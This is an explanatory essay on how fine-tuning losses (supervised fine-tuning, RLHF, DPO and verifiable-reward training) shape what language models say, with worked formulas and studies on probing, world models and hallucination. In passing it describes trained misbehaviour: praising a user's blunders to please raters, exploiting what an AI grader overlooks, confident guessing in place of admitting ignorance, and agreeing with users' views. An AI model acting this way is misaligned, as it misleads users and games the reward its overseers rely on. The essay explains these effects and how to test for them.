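# How Fine-Tuning Losses Shape What Language Models Say, and How to Test Whether They Hold a World Model

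## How language models are trained and where their answers come from

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models in two stages. First the network learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Then a second round of training, usually much shorter, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. The assistant's answers can therefore reflect both what the network learned while predicting text and what the second round trained it to write.

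### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models process text in chunks called tokens. A token is often a whole word, and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Splitting text this way can affect a model's answers. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

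Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Any single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

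Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. That number is the loss, and training consists of lowering it. For next-token prediction the loss is the cross-entropy, which comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gave 0.05, the loss is about 3.00. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. With logarithms to base 2, the two losses are 1 bit and about 4.3 bits, the length of code an ideal compressor would need for that token, which is why people often describe next-token training as compression of the training text. The training program averages the loss over many positions and works out how each of the network's weights, the adjustable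 numbers of which a large model has billions, contributed to it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The "true" token here is whichever one came next in the training text, even if the text is wrong. If a web page says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is the right prediction at that position and "Canberra" is a mistake.

A typical model has several dozen layers, which turn the tokens into probabilities. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer computes a new vector for each position in the text. These vectors are called activations. A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position use information from the vectors at earlier positions. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the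 activations are different for every input.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token, before any fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their data, code and intermediate versions. The team trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to prepare them for long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, this took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 processors, and turning it into an assistant took about nine more days.

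Those nine days are fine-tuning, also called post-training, which produces a fine-tuned model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to give those responses high probability. The loss is still cross-entropy, computed on different text. After that, developers typically train the model on judgments of responses instead of text to imitate. In one common method, the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and each whole response gets a score, called a reward, from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token, whereas training on human feedback works on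 the response as a whole and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Jurafsky and Martin count three stages of training where others count two, because they treat supervised fine-tuning and the training that follows it as separate stages.

The stages have become somewhat less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of base training to prepare the model for fine-tuning. Their base model was still trained only to predict text, but some of that text already looked like an assistant's. Fine-tuning's share of computing time is also growing, and Lambert expects it to keep growing. By his figures, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 5% as much computing time as training its base model.

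The effect of fine-tuning is easiest to see when a base model and a fine-tuned model are given the same prompt. Lambert gave "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, and to Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning it. The base model continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then went on to John McCain, an executive order, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009. The fine-tuned model named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped after two sentences.

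Both outputs contain the right name. The base model could already produce the fact, and fine-tuning visibly changed the selection of content, the style and the stopping point. Often a base model gives no usable answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that a base model given a question usually repeats it, adds further questions, supplies background, or answers in a way that people find unhelpful. These are all reasonable continuations of a web page with a question on it. Changing the prompt's layout may be enough to get the answer. Jurafsky and Martin put "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, so that one would expect "Charles" and then "Darwin" to be the likely next tokens. A base model may therefore fail to answer only because the prompt made some other continuation more likely.

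### Why the loss leaves the inside open

With a few exceptions discussed below, none of these losses contains a term for the activations. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the true token, and a reward depends on the text of the response. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, so it also depends only on outputs. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, likewise observes that the second stage, instruction and preference tuning, changes the target distribution but still uses a loss on tokens.

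Training therefore shapes activations only as far as they affect outputs, including later ones. Through attention, an activation that doesn't affect the next token may still affect the twentieth, and the loss at the twentieth will then shape it.

Different activations can produce the same scores. Let z be the last layer's activation vector and U the matrix that turns it into scores, so that the scores are Uz. For any invertible matrix G, replacing z with Gz and U with UG⁻¹ gives the scores UG⁻¹Gz, which equal Uz. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, although every number in the activation vector may have changed. Hong also describes a more serious case, in which U ignores part of z. That part can vary randomly from token to token while the model's next-token predictions remain the best possible.

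Good models can differ by more than such changes of coordinates, which a researcher could undo. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen and Marconato (2025) start from the principle that a measure of similarity should ignore any transformation that leaves the outputs unchanged. They prove, for a class of models that includes language models, that two models can have almost the same output probabilities and still have dissimilar representations, even when their losses are arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

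*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so that running one over all pixels draws a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent, the method used to train language models, to train another network that draws exactly the same skull. Each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, so they could display the units as pictures too. The bred network had largely separate, reusable controls for the parts of the image, while the trained one scattered information about a single feature across disconnected pieces that interfered with one another.

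The experiment shows that a network can produce good outputs without having good internals. It also suggests that when many internal structures would score equally well on the loss, the architecture, starting weights and search procedure determine which one a network ends up with. But these are toy networks, and one of them was not produced by gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't tell us what the inside of a language model looks like.

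Next-token training still constrains a model's activations. Hong proves that if the final activations are the same for two texts that call for different next-token probabilities, no later step can separate them, and the loss stays strictly above the best achievable. For example, a story in which the key is in the drawer and one in which it is in the coat will at some point need different continuations, and a model with the same final activations for both at that point will have a higher loss. Prediction can thus create pressure to keep track of such differences. However, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can look back at all earlier tokens at every step. It therefore has no built-in need to carry a compact running summary of the situation, and next-token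 training does not guarantee that one will form.

Their remedy is an exception to the rule about outputs. It adds a second loss, which trains the model so that a small helper network can predict the activations at the next token from those at the current one. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiment, also adds a pressure towards regular, compressible internals. Another exception is the load-balancing loss used in some models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) mentions such a loss, which the developers switched off while training on preference pairs. A load-balancing loss affects which sub-networks process each token but doesn't require them to represent anything in particular.

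### Two questions about an answer

Anyone judging a language model's answer has to ask whether it reflects something the model represents or only what fine-tuning rewarded, and whether there is a world model behind it. A world model is, roughly, an internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change, which the model uses to produce its outputs. The alternative is a lossy compression of the training text, perhaps combined with some heuristics. A lossy compression is a shorter encoding from which the original text can be rebuilt only approximately. Heuristics are rules that work on part of the data without tracking the underlying state.

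A wrong reply does not show that a model lacks the relevant information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six base models and their fine-tuned versions using probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from another model's activations. In every model, the probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly, both with and without a "not" in them. Yet when he asked the models whether the statements were true, the replies of several base models made no use of that information until the models were fine-tuned.

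On a different task, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. Laubrock asked the same models whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes again separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often leaned more strongly towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones. So the same general kind of training brought answers closer to what a model represents on one task and moved them further away on the other, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording of a reply which had happened.

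Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recalling facts. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a contest where models had to supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 as a base model completing unfinished sentences, and 0.568 as a fine-tuned model in its chat format. On a trial set of 100 areas, the base model's most frequent answer was right 88% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's 59%. The fine-tuned model got 58% when given the same unfinished sentences as the base model, so the prompt format does not explain the gap. In 8 to 12 tries per item, the base model gave the correct figure at least once for 95% of the items, and the fine-tuned model did so for 69%.

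Khalil and Mourad conclude that the fine-tuned model forgot facts, but its weights may still contain facts that it now very rarely produces. A dozen samples cannot distinguish these possibilities, and doing so would require looking at the activations. Fine-tuning also does not inevitably cause a loss this large, since the gap was 29 points for Gemma 3 but 8 for the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B. Still, the comparison shows that a fine-tuned model's failure to answer is poor evidence about what its base model learned.

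The base model's success is weak evidence that it has a world model. Suppose it completes "The total area of Vygozero is" with the right number, and we know that the number was stored in its weights without any fine-tuning. The model could still hold a long list of lakes and areas without representing where any lake lies, which lakes drain into which, or how the area would change if the water rose. Laubrock's probes are also limited evidence of a world model, because they found a single property of a sentence, whether it is true or false, and not a domain with states that change.

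A model might also have a world model that its answers don't reflect. For example, it might track every piece in a game of chess and still tell a user that a blunder was a fine move, because raters had preferred encouraging replies.

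## What each fine-tuning loss rewards

If raters prefer encouraging replies, a model trained on their ratings may well learn to praise blunders. One can often calculate such effects by hand. Every fine-tuning loss has an optimum, meaning the probabilities for the possible answers that score best on it, and for the common losses a short formula describes that optimum. Someone who knows the loss, the data and roughly what the model would have answered before fine-tuning can use the formula to make a first prediction.

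Four losses account for most fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning on automatic checks. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is a whole response, p is the model in training, and p_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the current training stage.

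### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss of base training. The model reads the prompt, but only the response counts towards the loss, as Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, explain:

loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. Over many examples, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the writers answer a vague question directly and 30% ask what the user meant, the model with the lowest loss does the same at those rates. That isn't always desirable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers.

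The formula also has no term for what the model knows. Suppose a writer looks up the year a small town got its railway station and answers "1887". The model hasn't stored the year, so it puts half of its probability on "I am not sure" and spreads the rest evenly over fifty years. The true year gets 1%, and the loss is about 4.6. Training can lower the loss by storing the year for this one town. It can also shift probability from the hedge to definite years in general, which would bring the true year to 2% and the loss to about 3.9. This general shift lowers the loss on every similar example. A model trained on many responses whose writers knew more than it did should therefore learn to name a year whether or not it has stored the right one. Writers who hedge about facts the model has stored will likewise train it to hedge.

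### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard version of RLHF comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Then, for 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any response a single number r(x, y). For a pair in which raters preferred y_w to y_l, its loss is

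loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The formula converts the gap between two responses' scores into a prediction of how often people would choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. The reward model's only information about the truth comes from the raters' choices, so if raters can't tell a right date from a wrong one, both dates will tend to get the same score.

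The raters' instructions also affect what the reward model learns. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different priorities from the ones used to judge the result.

In the last step the model writes its own responses to another 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts its weights to raise the average of

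r(x, y) − β ln[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

The second term is the KL penalty. Its logarithm, averaged over the model's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the model from over-optimising the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues note that it also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

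### The best answer probabilities under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write the objective as

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

Now define a candidate for the optimum, in which Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[p\*(y)/p_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into J makes p_ref cancel:

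J = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p\*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So p\* is the single best set of probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this form of the proof, though the result is much older.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model approximates the posterior. On this view, fine-tuning reweights answers that the reference model could already give. An answer that the reference model almost never gives will stay rare unless its reward is large compared with β.

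For predictions, the most useful consequence concerns two answers a and b, because Z drops out of their ratio:

p\*(a)/p\*(b) = p_ref(a)/p_ref(b) · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

Suppose the reference model answers a factual question correctly with probability 0.30, gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.20, and answers "I am not sure" with probability 0.50. If raters like confident answers and can't check them, both confident answers get a reward of 1 and the hedge gets 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies each confident answer's probability by e², about 7.39, and leaves the hedge's unchanged. This gives 2.217, 1.478 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 4.195, gives new probabilities of 0.53 for the right answer, 0.35 for the wrong one and 0.12 for the hedge.

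The probability of the wrong answer has risen from 20% to 35%, although no rater preferred it to the right one. The odds of right to wrong are still 3 to 2, so the model is still right 60% of the time when it commits to an answer, but it commits far more often. A user who sees only the confident tone might think the fine-tuned model is better informed, but the fine-tuning added no information.

The result is quite different if the raters can spot the wrong answer and give it −1. The table shows this case and some others.

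| Rewards for the three answers | β | Right | Wrong | "I am not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Right 1, wrong 1, hedge 0 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Right 1, wrong 1, hedge 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Right 1, wrong 1, hedge 0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Right 1, wrong −1, hedge 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Right 1, wrong 0, hedge 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
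| Right 1, wrong 1.5, hedge 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The hedge falls from 0.50 to 0.18 even with a penalty for errors. That is reasonable here because the reward identifies the right answer to this exact prompt, and the model can learn to give it. It would be less reasonable on a question the model has no basis for answering.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model and a training loop in which the model keeps writing new responses. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both. They turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β ln[p(y | x)/p_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z. Then they put this expression into the reward model's loss. That loss contains only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and what remains is a loss that one can compute directly from pairs:

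loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(y_w | x)/p_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[p(y_l | x)/p_ref(y_l | x)])

At the start, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

With enough judgments per pair, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Suppose that raters choose either confident answer over the hedge 73% of the time and split evenly between the right answer and the wrong one. Those choices correspond to a reward of 1 for each confident answer and 0 for the hedge. With β at 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest at the same probabilities as under RLHF, 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Switching from RLHF to DPO should therefore not change how much training favors unsupported confidence.

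But real datasets rarely contain hundreds of judgments on the same pair. When a pair has only one judgment, the preferred response has won 100% of the time, and −ln σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss then has no finite optimum, so in practice the gap stops growing when the developer stops training.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can improve while both probabilities fall. With β at 0.5, if the preferred response drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.02, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The 0.28 of probability they lose together moves to responses that no rater compared. It is therefore safer to predict which of two answers will become more likely relative to the other than to predict how often either will appear.

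### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can judge the response by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. It returns 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on these scores. The most common algorithm for it, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses pass or all of them fail.

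Dymetman works out the optimum when rewards are only 0 or 1. All correct responses get the same factor, exp(1/β), so they keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, the reference model with incorrect responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. A developer could also sample from the filtered model, though slowly, by sampling from the reference model and discarding incorrect responses.

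An honest "I am not sure" fails the check just as a wrong answer does. In the table's row for this case, the hedge and the wrong answer both become less likely, but the odds between them stay at 5 to 2. If the model can't find the right answer, only guessing has a chance of earning a reward. The next section covers how large this effect is in practice.

The check also covers only a small part of a response. Several pages of reasoning with a mistake in the middle score 1 if the last line is right. *PaperGym* (2026) points out that GRPO applies a single score to all tokens in a response alike. Training then makes the mistaken step more likely along with the good ones, so a rise in correct final answers is weak evidence that the written reasoning became more accurate.

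### Covering the examples or concentrating on the best

SFT and reward training also differ when several answers are acceptable. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the two methods use it in opposite directions. As Korbak and colleagues note, SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)], where q is the distribution of the examples and p is the model's distribution. Reward training with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the model to a target distribution p\*, Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p\*(y)], which is weighted by the model's own probabilities.

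*TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, explains that the SFT sum goes to infinity when the model's probability for an answer in the data goes to zero, whereas an answer with p(y) = 0 contributes nothing to the reward-training sum. SFT therefore requires the model to keep some probability on every example. If two answers are equally good and a model only ever gives one of them, its SFT loss is infinite, but its divergence under reward training is ln 2, about 0.69. Reward training can leave a model at that divergence if the model has limited capacity or was pushed towards one answer early in training.

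The difference between the two directions of KL divergence is only part of the explanation. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger problem is the optimum itself, which is often so concentrated that even perfect optimisation would give a narrow range of answers. The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At a β of 0.001, which the paper gives as an example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When rewards are equal, the reference model's bias remains, and lowering β does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to the others.

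Dymetman adds a reason why training may narrow the model's outputs even further. A real network usually can't match the filtered model exactly, and when β is small, the objective favours whichever reachable distribution has the fewest errors. His toy case has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate distribution is 93% correct and spreads its probability over the three correct outputs almost exactly as the filtered model does. Another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β is below about 0.06, the second scores better on the objective, because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its loss of variety.

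SFT doesn't always make a model cover every kind of response in its training data either. Klypa and Cherednichenko find that models give a narrower range of responses after SFT on small datasets, which they attribute partly to neglect of rare patterns in the data and partly to forgetting what was learned in base training. The penalty is infinite only when a probability is exactly zero, so a short training run can leave a rare kind of response with a very small probability while adding only modestly to the loss.

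SFT can also concentrate a model's probability on the most common token if the loss is changed. Some developers replace −ln p with −p, which trains the model to maximise the average probability of the example tokens. If 60% of the examples continue with one token and 40% with another, the average of −ln p is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the average of −p is lowest when it gives the more common token a probability of 1.

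The two losses also weight tokens differently. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each one pushes up the score of the correct token. The push is 1 − p for −ln p and p(1 − p) for −p. When the correct token has a probability of 0.01, the first is 0.99 and the second about 0.01. At 0.9 they are nearly equal, 0.10 and 0.09. So −ln p pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gave a low probability, where −p has little effect. The year of the railway station is such a token, so by this arithmetic −p should put much less pressure on a model to state facts it doesn't have, but it would also be poor at teaching new ones.

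The experiments of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. On mathematics, their models already gave the training solutions a high average probability (0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). That model averaged 36.5 on five tests after training with −p, and 22.7 after training with −ln p. On medical questions, the two losses did about equally well. On puzzles unlike anything in base training, where the average probability was around 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% after training with −ln p and none after training with −p.

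*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) derives essentially the same loss by treating SFT as reinforcement learning. In that form, ordinary SFT gives an example response a larger reward the less likely the model was to produce it, and weighting by the model's probability makes all the rewards equal. Which loss works better also seems to depend on the length of the responses. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found −p better for learning from simple written-out reasoning and −ln p better for long and complex reasoning.

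### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Most recipes use several of these losses in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 with SFT, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the first two stages, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. That SFT dataset is more than a hundred times as large as InstructGPT's. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same order for Olmo 2, the previous generation, with an automatic check in place of the learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, presents this as the normal pipeline and focuses on the last step.

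Learned reward models and DPO are both still in use. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model meant to run on users' own devices, the developers combined reward models, automatic checks and success at multi-step tasks in one reinforcement-learning stage. The recipe in *Limite 1B* (2026) includes one pass of DPO, with the logarithms averaged over the length of the response, followed by alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

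Both of these models also went through distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this and RLVR as two widely adopted methods. The teacher's feedback is much denser than RLVR's single 0 or 1, but it doesn't depend on whether the response is correct, and it limits the student to the teacher's level. Predicting a distilled model's answers therefore requires knowing what rewards shaped the teacher.

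When a model is fine-tuned in stages, each stage usually starts from the model the previous stage produced. Suppose SFT has taught a model to guess a year rather than hedge. Later reward training starts from a reference model that rarely hedges, and even a reward that mildly favours hedging may not bring it back.

### Where the predictions go wrong

All these formulas describe the optimum, but training may stop well short of it or head somewhere else. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that some implementations of the KL penalty don't adjust the weights as intended. The developers of Limite 1B report that prolonged reinforcement learning became unstable at their settings. Dymetman notes that some developers now omit the KL penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the objective then has no unique optimum, because any mixture of correct answers scores 1. Wrong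 answers should still lose probability, but how the correct ones divide it depends on where the model started and on the details of the algorithm.

A second difficulty is that the optimum defines the best responses only to the training prompts, while users write other prompts. Training can carry over to kinds of prompts that were rare in the data. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. But Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many tests. They also wrote ten versions of each of 541 prompts and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to about 78%, and Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8% of its score.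 GPT-5's drop is less alarming given the stricter scoring, since a model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would pass all ten versions only 66% of the time.

Yu and colleagues had a model write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned models on each set separately. On five mathematics tests, models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, although the SFT formula predicts that they should give wrong answers. They also improved on the training problems, where Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 percentage points from wrong solutions and 23.3 from correct ones. The models seem to have learned mainly to work step by step, a pattern common to both sets. The same may well be true of other SFT data, and it fits the railway example, in which the model learns to name a year more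 readily than it learns which year is correct.

Finally, the reward may be wrong. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training group with 69.6% accuracy. Small errors matter because the reward is exponentiated. If a wrong answer sounds a little more authoritative than the right one and gets a reward of 1.5 instead of 1, its probability rises from 20% to 60% in the example, as the table's last row shows. A KL penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the reference model, training with an explicit penalty achieves more measured reward but no more true reward than training without one.

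Automatic checks reduce this problem for arithmetic and code, but developers also want rewards for essays, advice and research plans. *PaperGym* describes an increasingly common approach, in which another language model grades each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. The model in training can then learn to exploit whatever the grader overlooks. The formula for the optimum still holds, but only with the scores the grader actually gives, and the developer may not know those scores for the strange responses that training eventually produces.

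## Three effects to check for in an answer: guessing, agreeing and sameness

The formulas for the optimum predict three effects in a fine-tuned model's answers. They predict that the model will guess if the reward gives no credit for "I am not sure", and that it will agree with the user if raters prefer answers that match their own views. They also predict that it will give much the same answer every time, even when several would be fine, because training on rewards concentrates probability on the answers that score best. Researchers have observed all three effects, but the evidence that fine-tuning causes them is stronger for some than for others.

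### Guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

The paper first explains why base models make such errors even if their training text contains none. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. If a calibrated model has learned that biographies state a birthday but has never seen a particular person's, it will spread its probability over the whole calendar and nearly always name a wrong date. For facts that follow no pattern,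 Kalai and his co-authors prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on an estimator from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

This bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable after fine-tuning. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated. Kalai and his co-authors argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and abstaining earns 0. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

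p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, so answering pays when

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 0, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. A penalty of 1 requires 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 requires 75%, and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use c = 0. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply the scoring rule to those results.

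| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with c = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score with c = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with c = 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 per error would reverse the ranking.

Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, but developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning on automatic checks also uses the same 1-or-0 grading as its reward. Grading therefore plausibly explains much of the guessing in current models, but this is an argument about incentives, and comparing finished models can't confirm it.

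The best-known comparison is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%.

Google's fine-tuning may discourage guessing more than other developers' does, but models from different companies also differ in their base training, their size and how long they reason before answering, any of which could affect their hallucination rates. Each model's rate is also calculated on a different set of questions, because the questions it answers correctly are excluded, even those it guessed. For example, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest makes 8 errors per 100 questions. A model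 that knows 80% and guesses wrong on two fifths of the rest makes the same number of errors, but its hallucination rate is four times as high. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Isolating the effect of the objective requires starting from the same base model and changing only the training signal. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They had the base model answer each trivia question 12 times and counted the wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. Then they fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but "I don't know" earned −3 under the first and 0 under the second. By the same reasoning as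 above, answering is always the better choice under the first reward, but only above 60% confidence under the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward guessed more often, while the other more often said that it didn't know.

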